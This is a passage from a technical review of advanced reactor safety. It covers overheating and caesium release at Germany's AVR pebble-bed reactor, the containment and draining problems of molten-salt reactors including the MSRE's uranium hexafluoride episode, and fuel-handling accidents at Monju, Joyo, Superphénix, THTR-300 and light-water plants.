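The AVR's moving bed had no thermometers, so its operators had to calculate the core's temperature. When they raised the average temperature of the helium leaving the core from 850 to 950°C in February 1974, they calculated that the hottest ball surfaces would reach 1,070°C. Simple tests between 1970 and 1972 had already found parts of the inner core up to 100°C hotter than calculated.

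In September 1986 the engineers began a better test. They put 190 graphite balls on top of the core, where it was hottest because the helium flowed upwards. Each ball contained 20 wires that melted at different temperatures between 650 and 1,280°C. When a ball came out at the bottom, the engineers could tell from which wires had melted how hot the gas around it had been.

They had to wait about 15 months for the first alarming results, and 46 of the balls were still inside when the reactor closed. The other 144 gave these results:

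| Highest gas temperature recorded | Balls fed to the inner core | Balls fed to the outer core |
|---|---|---|
| 920 to 1,072°C | 35% | 0% |
| 1,073 to 1,280°C | 58% | 69% |
| Above 1,280°C, with every wire melted | 7% | 31% |

The fuel balls' surfaces would have been about 20°C hotter than the gas. Nobody knows the highest temperature because no wire could record anything above 1,280°C. Moormann estimates that the hottest ball surfaces reached 1,380 to 1,420°C. The fuel particles inside a ball could be another 120 to 150°C hotter, and their permitted limit was 1,250°C.

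The operators then lost permission to run at 950°C, and from February 1988 they had to keep the helium at or below 810°C. They therefore couldn't repeat the test with wires that melted at higher temperatures. The reactor closed permanently at the end of that year.

The wires recorded only the highest temperature each ball reached, so they can't show where or when it occurred, or how much of the core was too hot. Strictly, the results apply only to the last months of 1986. Moormann thinks the overheating lasted for much of the reactor's life, because fairly little caesium was released during the test, and more should have escaped if the core had been unusually hot then. The inference is reasonable, but it gives no temperature for the mid-1970s, when most of the contamination occurred.

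### Poor fuel or too much heat

The early fuel was poor. It had uranium carbide kernels and no silicon carbide layer, and about 1 per cent of its uranium lay outside intact coatings. In 1973 the operators began to add 2,400 fuel balls of a faulty design with 40 per cent more uranium-235 than usual. In one of these balls, about half the particles failed.

In Nuclear Engineering International, Moormann gives three reasons why poor fuel can't be the whole explanation. Peach Bottom used the same kind of fuel that released much of the AVR's strontium, but that reactor's fuel released very little. Broken particles should also have let out more noble gases, such as krypton and xenon, but the AVR's noble gases rose only slightly while its caesium and strontium rose about a thousandfold. The caesium and strontium increase came soon after the operators raised the helium temperature to 950°C.

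The timing is the weakest of these arguments. The operators raised the temperature deliberately, so more caesium and strontium would have escaped even if their calculations had been right. Peach Bottom is better evidence because its operators measured core temperatures continuously and could be fairly sure that the fuel had not overheated. The noble gases suggest that most of the metal escaped through coatings that were still intact.

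Metals can do this because they diffuse slowly through solid layers. Moormann estimates how long a layer holds them back as

t = l² / (6D)

Here l is the thickness of the layer and D measures how fast the metal diffuses through it. D increases steeply with temperature, so hotter fuel leaks sooner. At 1,250°C, caesium takes 50 to 500 days to get through the 35-micrometre layer of silicon carbide in a modern TRISO particle. The fuel stays in a reactor for two to four years and spends about a third of that time in the hot part of the core.

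This also explains why the operators noticed the contamination so late. They watched for noble gases as a warning sign, but intact coatings hold those gases back while letting some caesium through. The tube that sampled the hot helium also sat in a cooler part of the gas stream and gave readings that were too low. Until 1988, a calculation error hid much of the caesium that it did detect.

Moormann accepts that fuel quality mattered. He attributes 10 to 30 per cent of the caesium released between 1974 and 1978 to the faulty batch, and estimates that the strontium contamination would have been 10 to 30 times lower if the reactor had used only modern fuel. Poor fuel and overheating are compatible explanations, since early fuel leaked badly at temperatures it should never have reached.

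### Why the core was so hot

One possible reason for the overheating was that some of the helium flowed around the core instead of through it. Part of this flow was deliberate, to cool the control rods, but several calculations left it out. Moormann accepts that this omission made their estimates of the core's temperature 40 to 70°C too low. Other specialists have suggested that flow around the core was the main cause of the overheating. Moormann disagrees, because it would have heated the whole core fairly evenly, whereas the hot places moved slowly, about as fast as the balls rearranged themselves.

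He suspects the balls packed together. Gaps make up about 40 per cent of the volume of a loose heap, but only 26 per cent in the tightest possible packing. Less helium flows through a tightly packed region, and the fuel there produces more heat per cubic metre. He estimates that a dense cluster of a few thousand balls could be several hundred degrees hotter than its surroundings.

Nobody has shown that such clusters formed in the AVR. Its builders had cut indentations into the walls to prevent them, and these worked in experiments with small metal balls at room temperature. The AVR also had faults of its own, including a feed tube that dropped balls half a metre off centre. In the AVR's loss-of-coolant test, which had no forced flow, temperatures measured by similar balls with melting wires matched the calculations. The error therefore probably involved the helium flow, but both the clusters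 and the AVR's own faults fit that result.

If helium flowing around the core was the main cause, better design and calculation could fix the problem. If the balls packed together, other pebble-bed reactors could have hot spots too, and their operators would have trouble finding them.

### What the two sides conceded

The Jülich centre and the AVR's owner commissioned an independent review after the Fukushima accident. The four reviewers came from the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, and from senior posts in German nuclear safety. They started with about 200 documents and met Moormann three times. In their report, *Der Versuchsreaktor AVR*, Küppers, Hahn and colleagues (2014) accepted that the temperatures and contamination had been unexpectedly high, and presented Moormann's explanation alongside that of the reactor's supporters. They also warned that some questions could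 no longer be answered and that a few documents contradicted one another.

Moormann and Streich write in *Kugelhaufenreaktoren* that the review confirmed the main points of critics' suspicions, voiced since 2006, about concealed incidents and problems. Moormann was one of those critics, so he is partly judging his own work. But there was little left to dispute about the overheating itself, since the operators had lost permission to run at 950°C because of it in 1988.

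The disagreement about caesium matters more for new reactors. According to Moormann's 2009 paper, another study of AVR fuel reached conclusions similar to his about strontium but found that modern fuel had released practically no caesium. He argues that the study ignored diffusion through intact coatings. In 1987, when modern fuel made up most of the core, the hot helium carried at least 0.1 per cent of the caesium the core was producing. Less than 0.02 per cent of the uranium lay outside intact coatings, so most of the caesium in the helium must have come through them.

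That is good evidence that intact coatings leak in an overheated core, but weaker evidence that they leak at the temperatures the fuel was designed for. The AVR's helium carried about a seventh as much caesium at 700°C as at 930°C. Damaged particles and stray uranium could account for this smaller amount if they had lost all their caesium, though Moormann thinks that unlikely.

### A reactor vessel full of concrete

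The original plan was to remove the fuel and seal the reactor. When a state-owned company took over the AVR in 2003, it decided to dismantle the plant so the land could be reused, according to the Öko-Institut (2015). The whole contaminated circuit was inside the reactor vessel. Workers couldn't take the vessel apart safely, so they filled it with light concrete to hold the dust in place. The filled vessel weighs about 2,000 tonnes and was to be stored nearby for at least 30 to 60 years, until someone decides how to dispose of it.

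The vessel also had to be moved because strontium had contaminated the soil around the reactor. Water from the 1978 leak had washed about 1,500 GBq of strontium out of the circuit, and some of that water later escaped into the ground. Moormann reports up to 1,200 becquerels of strontium per kilogram of soil. Moormann and Streich put the total cost of disposing of the reactor, which produced 15 MW of electricity, at 1.5 to 2 billion euros.

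### Modern fuel in newer pebble beds

Modern TRISO fuel should reduce the contamination substantially but not eliminate it. It has about a hundredth as much uranium outside intact coatings as the AVR's first fuel, and its oxide kernels hold strontium better than carbide kernels did. Caesium retention improves less. The AVR's own engineers estimated that better fuel would have cut the caesium release by a factor of eight, and Moormann thinks the factor is somewhat lower. One early type of coating, a thick layer of dense carbon, held caesium better than silicon carbide does.

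Researchers in the Netherlands irradiated five of the best German fuel balls at centre temperatures of up to 1,250°C. More than ten times as many particles failed as expected, and the balls released significant amounts of caesium and silver. An operator's mistake briefly made the fuel 250 to 300°C hotter, though this probably didn't cause the large release. In a similar test run about 150°C cooler, the release of noble gases stayed normal. Moormann concluded that designers should lower the fuel's temperature limit by 100 to 150°C.

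The HTR-PM heats its helium to about 750°C, while most of the AVR's contamination occurred above 900°C. This gives it a large temperature margin that the AVR lacked, and Moormann considered such cooler designs more realistic. But its core is about four times as tall as the AVR's, and its helium flows downwards, pressing the balls together. Moormann expects friction in modern cores to be about ten times as great and suggests that designers of a 400 MW (thermal) reactor should allow for 50 to 100 kilograms of dust a year. More dust gives caesium more loose material to settle on, though it doesn't release more caesium from the fuel.

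Designers predicted that between 2,000 and 20,000 GBq of caesium would build up in the circuit of a reactor of 200 to 400 MW (thermal), without allowing for overheating like the AVR's. Moormann calculates that German dose rules would permit only about 40 GBq without a gas-tight containment, but more than 20,000 GBq with a gas-tight containment and a filter. These limits assume that a quarter of the caesium escapes and include a safety factor of five. If only 1 per cent escaped, the limit without a containment would be 1,000 GBq, still less than the designers predicted.

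The designers of the HTR-Modul avoided this problem by arguing that their largest ducts were as strong as pressure vessels and would not suddenly break. If they were right, the dust would mostly stay where it was. If such a duct did break, the first burst of helium would be heavily contaminated, and venting it unfiltered would be hard to justify.

HTGRs with fixed graphite blocks largely avoid the dust and the uncertain movement of fuel, and operators can put thermometers in their cores. But caesium can diffuse through intact coatings in both block and pebble-bed reactors if the fuel gets very hot.

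## Molten-salt reactors and the containment of liquid fuel

In a molten-salt reactor (MSR), the fuel is part of the liquid that cools the reactor. Advocates say that the reactor loses power as the fuel heats and expands, and that in an emergency the fuel can drain by gravity into cooled tanks. A small American reactor, the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE), ran well on these principles in the 1960s. But liquid fuel has no pellets, coatings or cladding to hold its fission products, and some escape as gas even in normal operation. In a large MSR, the salt might also have to drain within about ten minutes. The MSRE's worst fuel problem came after it shut down, when uranium escaped from the stored salt for years before anyone noticed.

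### Expansion instead of control rods

The most detailed design that IRSN assessed was the Molten Salt Fast Reactor, a 3,000 MW (thermal) concept from CNRS, the French national research centre. It would have 18 cubic metres of fuel salt, half of it in the core, and no control rods. The salt would go round its circuit every three or four seconds at 700 to 770°C. The salt boils at about 1,800°C, so the circuit would need less than 5 bar of pressure.

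If the plant removes less heat, the fuel salt warms and expands, and some of it moves out of the core into overflow tanks. With less fuel in the core, more neutrons escape, and the Doppler effect lowers reactivity further. The *Review of Generation IV Nuclear Energy Systems* describes calculations in which the power settles within a few tens of seconds. The liquid responds faster than a solid core because fission heats the salt directly, while the steel in a sodium-cooled reactor takes time to warm.

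The flow also carries some of the fission products that release delayed neutrons out of the core, so about half of these neutrons appear outside it. This leaves a smaller margin before reactivity reaches one dollar, the point at which the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The designers calculate that the reactor would still tolerate a 1 per cent increase in reactivity within one second, which would take it past one dollar. But even half that increase would leave the salt about 100°C hotter until someone corrected the cause. The chain reaction would be stable, but the metal might fail, since the designers want to keep it below about 700°C.

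The salt can also get too cold. It freezes at 585°C, and if all the fuel pumps stopped, it could block the heat exchanger tubes in less than a minute. The designers plan bypasses to keep some of it moving.

### Ten minutes to drain the salt

Expansion stops the chain reaction but not the decay heat. One hour after shutdown, the French reactor would still produce about 32 MW. If all of that stayed in the salt, each cubic metre would give off 1.8 MW, more than 50 times as much as in the HTR-PM's core. After a rapid loss of cooling, the salt would approach 1,200°C in about ten minutes. IRSN reports that the salt would have to drain within 10 to 20 minutes to save the parts of the circuit without heat shielding.

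The usual drain is a freeze plug, a short length of pipe in which a stream of cooling gas keeps the salt solid. If the power fails, the gas stops, the plug melts, and the fuel drains into the tanks. This works only if enough heat reaches the plug in time and no other frozen salt blocks the pipe. The tanks need a shape that prevents a chain reaction, enough room for the fuel, and a way to lose heat for as long as the fuel stays there. In the French design, they stand in several thousand cubic metres of water, which passes the heat to the outside air by convection.

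The hardest part is draining the salt in time. Lyman cites estimates that the French reactor would reach 1,200°C in 8 to 22 minutes. In one calculation, the salt drained in 95 seconds, but it took more than 20 minutes if the plugs melted only partly or solid fuel got in the way. A 2019 study concluded that a plug melted only by decay heat was "likely to be unfeasible". IRSN judged that an MSR's safety depends largely on how reliably and how fast its salt drains.

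The French design has both active and passive valves, and a weak spot in the floor of the core. If the valves failed, the floor would give way there first and drop the salt into the tanks. IRSN was not sure this would work, because the hottest parts of the reactor are not near the floor. But it accepted that if the salt reached the tanks, the accident should not release radioactive material into the environment.

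Terrestrial Energy, which is developing a 440 MW (thermal) MSR, has dropped the freeze plug and instead limits the size of the core so that convection can cool the fuel in place. This is probably the better approach, because the fuel no longer has to drain through a valve in time. But it gives up the economies of scale of a large reactor, as the designers of small HTGRs did. Nobody has yet shown that convection would be enough in every accident. Lyman quotes a 2017 review for the US Department of Energy which found that MSRs might still need active safety systems.

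IRSN also feared that hot salt could break through into the pool of water and cause a steam explosion. It noted that the designers had not planned the outer barriers to withstand one, and said that no relevant experiments existed. But Holcomb (2017), in *Module 9*, part of a training course for NRC staff, describes an Oak Ridge experiment from the 1950s. Engineers forced 229 kilograms of salt at 816°C, containing a little irradiated uranium, into a tank of hot water in less than a minute. The water boiled violently, but very little steam reached the surface, and the engineers detected no radioactivity outside the water. The result is reassuring, though the French reactor would hold more than a hundred times as much salt.

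### What replaces the pellets and cladding

In a light-water reactor, the ceramic pellets hold most of the fission products and the cladding holds the gases that seep out. A molten-salt reactor (MSR) has neither, so the first barrier is the wall of the fuel circuit, including the thin tubes of the heat exchangers. Lyman calls the claim that liquid fuel can't melt down a tautology. He points out that light-water reactor fuel usually takes several hours to melt after it loses cooling, which gives operators time to act, while an MSR's structures could fail within minutes.

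The salt retains some fission products. Caesium, strontium and the lanthanides form stable fluorides that dissolve in it, and most of the iodine stays there too. If salt leaks out, its surface should freeze, and the low pressure provides little force to spread it. A small leak from an MSR could therefore be less harmful than one would expect from the loss of two barriers.

Xenon and krypton escape from the salt. Operators want xenon-135 out of the core because it absorbs neutrons, and helium bubbles sweep it into an off-gas system of tanks, filters and charcoal beds. Lyman estimates that the flow of these gases out of the fuel would be hundreds of thousands of times greater than in an LWR of similar size. Most of the gas decays within days, but the French designers expect to store krypton-85 and tritium for about 100 years.

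The gases decay into solid fission products, which build up in the filters. IRSN warns that these may produce considerable heat, so the off-gas system needs its own cooling and shielding. Noble metals such as ruthenium cause a similar problem. They neither dissolve in the salt nor leave with the gas, and many stick to the heat exchanger tubes. Holcomb notes that the tubes could get too hot after the salt had drained away. The operator would therefore still have to cool this equipment after draining the fuel safely.

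Caesium-137 forms mostly from xenon-137, a gas with a half-life of under four minutes. Lyman argues that nearly all the caesium would therefore end up outside the fuel, and that a 1,000 MW (electric) MSR could send as much caesium-137 into its off-gas system in two months as Fukushima released into the environment.

The MSRE's record doesn't support "nearly all". The reactor ran for the equivalent of 13,172 hours at its full power of about 7.3 MW. If about 6 per cent of fissions lead to caesium-137, some 7,000 curies should have remained by the late 1990s. *Removal of Uranium and Salt from the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment*, by Peretz, Rushton and colleagues, reports measurements of about 5,500 curies in the stored fuel salt, so nearly four-fifths of the caesium had stayed in the salt. But the MSRE removed its gas slowly. A reactor that bubbled helium through every loop could remove much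 more of the xenon before it decayed into caesium, and the French designers intend to do this, partly to keep caesium out of the fuel. Lyman's figure is best read as an upper limit, but even a fraction of that amount would make the off-gas system a serious hazard in an accident.

Moltex, another developer, would seal its fuel salt in metal tubes long enough for the xenon-137 to decay inside them. This restores the cladding but makes the fuel harder to adjust while the reactor runs.

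### What the MSRE showed

The MSRE ran at Oak Ridge from June 1965 to December 1969. It had a graphite moderator and circulated uranium fluoride in a mixture of lithium, beryllium and zirconium fluorides at about 650°C. It had no turbine, and a radiator released its heat into the air. Haubenreich and Engel report in *Experience with the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment* that the reactor sustained a chain reaction for 80 per cent of its last 15 months on uranium-235 fuel, a very good result for the first reactor of its kind.

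The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE) was also stable. During one test, a control rod stuck in the withdrawn position, and the power rose and then fell again without anyone intervening. Lyman cites later analyses which found that heating a graphite-moderated MSR can raise its reactivity, and he applies this finding to the MSRE, but the test suggests that it did not hold there. His objection still matters for larger designs with more graphite, which may behave differently.

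Most of the difficulties were in containing the fuel and its by-products:

| Problem | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The off-gas lines plugged repeatedly | Oil leaked from the fuel pump and caught fission products | A larger, redesigned filter |
| The metal cracked along its grain boundaries | Tellurium, a fission product, attacked the surface | An improved alloy, or a change in salt chemistry |
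| The vessel became brittle | Neutron damage | The same improved alloy |
| A freeze valve that isolated a drain tank cracked | A modification had stopped the pipe from flexing | None, as the reactor was closing |

The tellurium cracks were shallow and did not stop the MSRE from operating. Holcomb says they would be unacceptable in thin-walled parts that have to last for decades, and in an MSR such parts are the first barrier around the fuel. Adding 1 to 2 per cent niobium to the nickel alloy reduces the cracking, as does keeping the salt less oxidising. Both remedies worked in tests, but no reactor has relied on them for decades.

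The freeze valve on the main fuel drain had to open within 15 minutes, and the operators learned to keep it only just frozen. A different valve, which isolated a drain tank, cracked during its last cycle and let xenon, krypton and iodine into the reactor cell. Even after the salt had drained, radiation in the cell was 3,000 to 5,000 roentgens an hour, enough to give a person a fatal dose in about ten minutes, so maintenance crews had to work with remote tools.

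Tritium was harder to contain because it passes through hot metal. Neutrons produce it from the lithium in the salt. Haubenreich (1970), in *Tritium in the MSRE*, calculated that the fuel salt produced about 40 curies of tritium a day at full power. According to *Molten Salt Reactor Experiment*, an online encyclopaedia article, between 6 and 10 per cent of the tritium reached the air through the heat-removal system. If so, a very small reactor released a few curies a day in normal operation.

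### Uranium in the pipes

When the MSRE closed, its operators drained the fuel salt into two tanks and let it freeze. Radiation in frozen salt breaks up the fluorides and frees fluorine, which recombines with the salt if it is warm but escapes as gas if it is cold. Oak Ridge National Laboratory knew this soon after the shutdown and noted that keeping the salt above 200°C would prevent the gas from escaping. The operators instead let the salt cool and warmed it for two weeks each year to make the fluorine recombine.

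This precaution, heating the salt every year, probably made matters worse. Later experiments showed that heating solid salt in the presence of fluorine turns uranium tetrafluoride into uranium hexafluoride, which evaporates easily. *Chemical aspects of the trapping and recovery of uranium hexafluoride and fluorine* confirms that Oak Ridge had expected the fluorine but not the hexafluoride. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal watchdog, the operators stopped the heating after 1989 because they suspected it of causing abnormal radiation levels.

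In March 1994, engineers sampled the gas in the pipes, expecting a few parts per million of uranium hexafluoride and fluorine. They found up to 8 per cent uranium hexafluoride and 50 per cent fluorine, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Ending the MSRE*. As a precaution, managers evacuated the building, which was being used for offices and laboratories.

The tanks originally received 37.6 kilograms of uranium, mostly uranium-233, which can also be used in nuclear weapons. Peretz and colleagues report that about half of the uranium had left the salt. About 2.6 kilograms had collected at the top of a charcoal bed, in a pipe about 15 centimetres wide that stood in water. The safety board judged that this deposit could conceivably have started a chain reaction. The fluorine had also combined with the charcoal to form compounds that could react violently if heated.

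Workers drained the water and filled the space around the charcoal bed with carbon dioxide. They pumped the gas out through chemical traps after injecting chlorine trifluoride to loosen plugs in the pipes. By early 1998 they had recovered 14 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride and made the charcoal safe with ammonia. They planned to remove the charcoal with a remote-controlled manipulator and a vacuum system. Holcomb puts the cost of the clean-up in the tens of millions of dollars.

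Energy from Thorium's *1997 DOE MSRE Disposition Study* (2006), a post on a blog that promotes these reactors, attributes the problem to how the fuel was stored, not to the reactor. The operators could have removed the uranium from the salt before letting it cool, as they had done in 1968 when they changed fuels. This defence is fair, since the problem had a known remedy. But spent LWR fuel is a solid oxide that doesn't turn into gas when it cools, so its owners can put off deciding how to dispose of it without this risk, whereas an MSR's owner has to treat the fuel or keep it warm.

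### Reactors in China and the United States

In 2015 IRSN saw no likelihood that anyone would build even an experimental MSR before 2050, but China started one in 2023. TMSR-LF1, a 2 MW (thermal) reactor at Wuwei in Gansu province, received its operating licence that June and started its first chain reaction in October. Wu and Li (2025) report in *China achieves 1st thorium-to-uranium fuel conversion in molten salt reactor* that it reached full power by June 2024.

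The operators added thorium in October 2024, and a year later they announced that some of it had turned into uranium-233. This was a modest advance in fuel supply, not in safety. World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel* gives the conversion ratio as about 0.1, or roughly one new fissile atom for every ten the reactor consumes.

The American projects are at an earlier stage. In 2024 the NRC gave Abilene Christian University in Texas a construction permit for a research MSR of up to 1 MW (thermal). Natura Resources, the company developing the reactor, is now also using a faster route through the Department of Energy, which approved its safety design agreement in July 2026. World Nuclear News' *Molten salt reactor gets US safety design approval* (2026) describes this as the first step on that route. The agreement sets the design requirements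 and the approach to safety analysis, but does not authorise the reactor to operate.

These reactors can provide evidence about corrosion, tritium and off-gas systems, which take years of operation to assess, but they are too small to test whether a large MSR could drain in time. One hour after shutdown, TMSR-LF1 produces about 21 kW of decay heat, compared with 32 MW in the French design. The 100 MW (thermal) demonstration reactor that China plans to complete by 2035 would produce about 1 MW.

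## Accidents while moving fuel

A molten-salt reactor circulates its fuel through pipes, but other reactors need machines to move solid fuel into and out of the core. Faults in these machines have kept several sodium-cooled reactors shut for months or years, and in May 1986 a fault in the fuel feed of a German pebble-bed reactor released radioactive dust. No published account shows that any of these accidents harmed people outside the plant. Light-water reactors have had handling accidents too, including one in Hungary that damaged 30 fuel assemblies.

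### How the three types refuel

To refuel an LWR, the operators shut it down, take the head off the vessel and flood the space above it. The water cools the fuel, shields the workers and lets them watch as a crane carries each assembly to a storage pool. The cooling is essential because ten days after shutdown, each of the roughly 190 assemblies in a 3,000 MW (thermal) PWR still gives off about 35 kilowatts on average.

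*Accident at Monju*, an article in the Japanese anti-nuclear newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo, points out that an SFR's vessel stays closed during refuelling because air must not reach the sodium. The operators turn large rotating plugs in the lid to bring a gripper above the assembly they want. Since the sodium is opaque, the crew works blind, as Sauvage puts it, and relies on instruments to track the machinery and on ultrasound to check that nothing is in the way. If an assembly is still sticking up when a plug turns, the plug can bend it.

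A pebble-bed reactor refuels while it is running, because machinery can replace used balls as they circulate. Operators don't have to load a year's fuel in advance, so the core needs less excess reactivity. A single ball is much easier to cool than an LWR assembly. In the HTR-PM, each ball produces about 600 watts at full power. An hour after the reaction stops, it produces only about 6 watts. But the balls have to pass through pipes and locks where they can jam or break, and weapons inspectors have to keep count of them.

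### Bent assemblies at FBTR and Joyo

The Fast Breeder Test Reactor (FBTR) at Kalpakkam in India is a 40 MW (thermal) SFR. In May 1987, its operators were moving a fuel assembly from the core to the edge when the gripper failed to release it. They tried several other positions without success, then decided to remove the assembly from the reactor. It stuck halfway up the six-metre guide tube, so they pulled it out by force.

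The assembly's head and foot were bent and its body was bowed, but none of its fuel pins had failed. The gripper and guide tube were also bent, and the tube no longer fitted through the opening in the lid. The operators' paper in the IAEA volume lists this among four events that led to very long shutdowns. Sauvage classes this and a similar event 20 years later at Joyo, a Japanese experimental SFR, as accidents caused by turning the plug.

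At Joyo, a test assembly failed to detach from the mechanism that held it and ended up bent over on a storage rack inside the vessel, according to Sekine, Ashida and colleagues (2009) from JAEA, the Japanese agency that runs the reactor. It also damaged the underside of the upper core structure, a large component that hangs from the rotating plug. The operators could no longer turn the plug freely, so they could not refuel normally.

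The designers had never expected anyone to replace the upper core structure. The dose rate at the surface of the damaged parts was more than 100 sieverts an hour, enough to give a fatal dose within minutes. Workers had to lift the structure into a thick iron cask without seeing it, while keeping air away from sodium at about 200°C. JAEA's *Demonstration of the In-Vessel Repair Technology within the Fast Reactor “JOYO”* reports that the work took about 5,300 person-days. Workers finished the repair in December 2014, seven and a half years after the accident. The highest dose to any worker was about 0.25 millisieverts, roughly what a person receives from natural background radiation in five weeks.

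Both accidents were mechanical, but the sodium made them worse because the crews couldn't see through it. If they had been able to see the assembly, they would probably have noticed that it was still attached or in the way. The sodium also made the repair much harder, although engineers at Joyo did the work with very little radiation exposure.

Sodium can also obstruct the machinery more gradually. At BN-600 in Russia, sodium vapour rose through a gap in the lid and solidified in the bearings of a rotating column. By 1997 the force needed to turn the column had reached about 60 per cent of the permitted maximum. The staff partly withdrew the column from the reactor, which nobody had done before at a reactor of this type, and cleaned the bearings, after which the column worked properly again.

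### The machine that fell at Monju

On 26 August 2010, less than four months after Monju restarted, operators clearing up after refuelling began to lift out a 3.3-tonne machine that passes fuel between the core and the exit from the vessel. The machine had risen about two metres when it slipped from the gripper and fell back into the reactor.

JAEA's report on the cause, *高速増殖原型炉もんじゅ 炉内中継装置の落下に係る原因と対策等の報告について* (2012), traces the fall to a loose screw. The gripper had two claws, and a flat rod moved between them to spread them apart. A screwed joint held the rod in place, and the manufacturer assumed that the rod could not rotate. But vibration gradually loosened the joint until the rod turned sideways and the claws no longer opened properly. One claw then carried the whole weight. The operators checked the load to confirm that the gripper was holding the machine, but the check measured only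 the total weight, so the reading was normal.

The original joint had not come loose because the manufacturer had put adhesive on the thread. Nobody had asked for the adhesive or recorded it, and workers left it out when they replaced the part in 2003. Operators lifted 15 other items at Monju with grippers, and according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Failure to Remove Monju Fuel Relay Device*, all of those grippers were designed to prevent rotation.

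The fall released at most about 65 kilojoules, roughly the energy of a small car at 40 kilometres an hour. The machine had not damaged the vessel wall, although JAEA initially warned that it might have, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials report *Accident at the Monju fast breeder reactor* (2010). Tsukimori calculated in *Collision Behavior Analysis at the Drop of Monju IVTM* (2013) that the machine's flange and the surface it struck had deformed and absorbed much of the impact. JAEA estimated that the structure around the core had moved by no more than 0.07 millimetres and sprung back.

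The guide that the machine had struck was under sodium, so engineers could not look at it directly. They measured the dents in the machine, reproduced them on test pieces and used calculations to infer the damage to the guide. The machine was bent at a joint and could not be removed by the normal method. JAEA removed it, together with the sleeve around it, on 24 June 2011, ten months after the fall, and then had to build a replacement. By that time the Fukushima accident had changed the prospects of every Japanese reactor, and Monju never ran again.

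JAEA was also late in telling the authorities. The worker who noticed the fall told only his superior, not the shift supervisor, and the section head wanted to establish the technical facts first. JAEA found that this section, which both operated and maintained the fuel-handling equipment, believed it had to solve such problems itself. The delay was much less serious than the cover-up after the 1995 fire, but it was awkward for an operator that needed to regain public trust.

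### The cracked storage drum at Superphénix

At Superphénix, used fuel was supposed to go from the reactor to a revolving drum in a tank of sodium to cool before workers washed it and put it in water. In 1987 the tank leaked, and engineers found extensive cracking in it. The designers had chosen a steel, 15D3, that was not fully compatible with sodium. Sauvage reports that the same steel cracked at SNR-300, the German reactor at Kalkar. Staff at Superphénix had also failed to act on alarms in the control room, so the cracks spread unnoticed.

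The reactor shut down on 25 May 1987 because of the leak. The technical work lasted until March 1988, and the administrative procedures before the restart took another 13 months. French engineers from the utility and the manufacturer rated the leak level 2 on the seven-level international scale of nuclear events, on which Fukushima is level 7. They judged that it had not endangered the reactor.

But the repair never restored the plant's ability to store hot fuel. The operators had to let used fuel cool in the core before unloading it, which meant a long outage at every refuelling. The leak had little effect on safety, but the engineers concluded that these outages had ended any hope of covering the running costs of the world's largest SFR.

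### Dust and broken balls at THTR-300

The THTR-300 pebble-bed reactor at Hamm in Germany released radioactive dust on 4 May 1986, eight days after the Chernobyl explosion. In the usual account, a ball had stuck in the feed pipe, and dusty helium escaped while the operators tried to free it. Wirtschaftsministerium Nordrhein-Westfalen (2016), a report by the state ministry that regulates the plant, attributes the release to an operating error in the feed system that caused a control drive to malfunction. In a short time, the plant released most of its half-year limit for radioactive dust. As at the AVR, radioactive material clung to the dust.

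People still dispute whether the operator tried to hide the release. The ministry says that the operator reported the release to the regulator on 8 May, although it had no legal duty to. The Pirate Party's group in the state parliament claimed in 2016 that the operator had at first denied the event and that the regulator found out from an anonymous tip.

The party also alleged that the release was deliberate. Its source was Hermann Schollmeyer, a former employee of Brown, Boveri, one of the companies involved in the plant. He said that broken balls had overloaded the fuel system, that the filters needed to clean it had not arrived, and that a manager decided to blow the debris out while Chernobyl's fallout was passing overhead. The ministry questioned the operating company, a former shift leader, two former regulators and an expert. It also telephoned Schollmeyer, who repeated the allegation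 but said he had no evidence beyond his own statements.

The party pointed out that protactinium-233, which forms in thorium fuel and could not have come from Chernobyl, had been found near the plant. The ministry replied that the reactor released some protactinium-233 in normal operation, and that the isotope had made up about 8 per cent of the radioactivity in the dust released in the first quarter of 1986. The protactinium therefore shows that the reactor released dust, which nobody disputes, but not that anyone released it on purpose. The allegation of intent rests on one man's account. It is unlikely to reach a court, because the time limit for prosecution ran out long ago.

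The broken balls are better documented. The AVR's designers had kept its control rods out of the pebble bed, but the THTR-300's shutdown rods pushed down into its bed. In *The Situation of the THTR in October 1989*, Baumer linked the breakage to shutdowns during commissioning, when the rods had to be forced into a tightly packed bed. Near the end of operation, 0.6 per cent of the balls coming out of the reactor were damaged. Baumer, a director of a utility that owned 31 per cent of the operating company, said this did not affect safety. His best evidence is that the radioactivity of the helium did not rise with the number of broken balls. This is plausible because the coatings on the fuel particles can survive when the graphite around them cracks.

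Baumer also insisted that the reasons for closing the plant were "by no means technical", but his figures suggest that fuel handling contributed. The reactor was available for 61.7 per cent of 1987 and 52.4 per cent of 1988, and he names the fuel-circulation system as a cause of the lost time. The financial plan assumed 70 per cent, and he says the shortfall led to high losses that used up much of the fund meant to cover them. The other causes of the closure were political disputes and rising estimates of decommissioning costs. Later designers could avoid the breakage by keeping the rods out of the bed, as in the HTR-PM, where they move in channels in the surrounding graphite.

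### Handling accidents at light-water reactors

Accidents happen at LWRs even though crews can see the fuel. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-77* (1990) describes a crew that lifted the structure above a reactor's core without noticing that two fuel assemblies were hanging from it, one of which fell. The crane had a load cell, but the structure and the two assemblies together weighed about 55.5 tonnes, less than the 57 tonnes the procedure allowed, so the reading caused no concern. At Monju, too, a bad grip went unnoticed because the weight reading was within the accepted range.

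The supplement, the NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-77* (1991), traced the accident to the previous refuelling, when the crew had bumped the structure against its stand and bent some guide pins without realising it. The pins then jammed in the assemblies and deformed some fuel rods. No radioactivity escaped, and the crew freed the second assembly without trouble.

Smaller mishaps recur. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Perils of New Nuclear Fuel* describes fuel bundles that caught on the edge of a storage rack, came loose from the crane and toppled over. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, workers lowered the water in the pool and stood on plywood boards to guide the bundles into the rack. HTGRs with fixed blocks have also had trouble handling fuel. According to an NRC review of Fort St. Vrain, its fuel-handling mishap could have happened at other types of reactor.

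The accident at Paks in Hungary was much more serious. In April 2003, 30 used fuel assemblies from a PWR were in a cleaning tank at the bottom of a pool. Too little water flowed through the tank, so the fuel overheated, its cladding broke, and radioactive gas escaped from the building. The authorities rated the accident at level 3, one level above the Superphénix leak. The tank was under several metres of water, but it was closed, so the workers could not see the fuel.

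### Public danger and lost time

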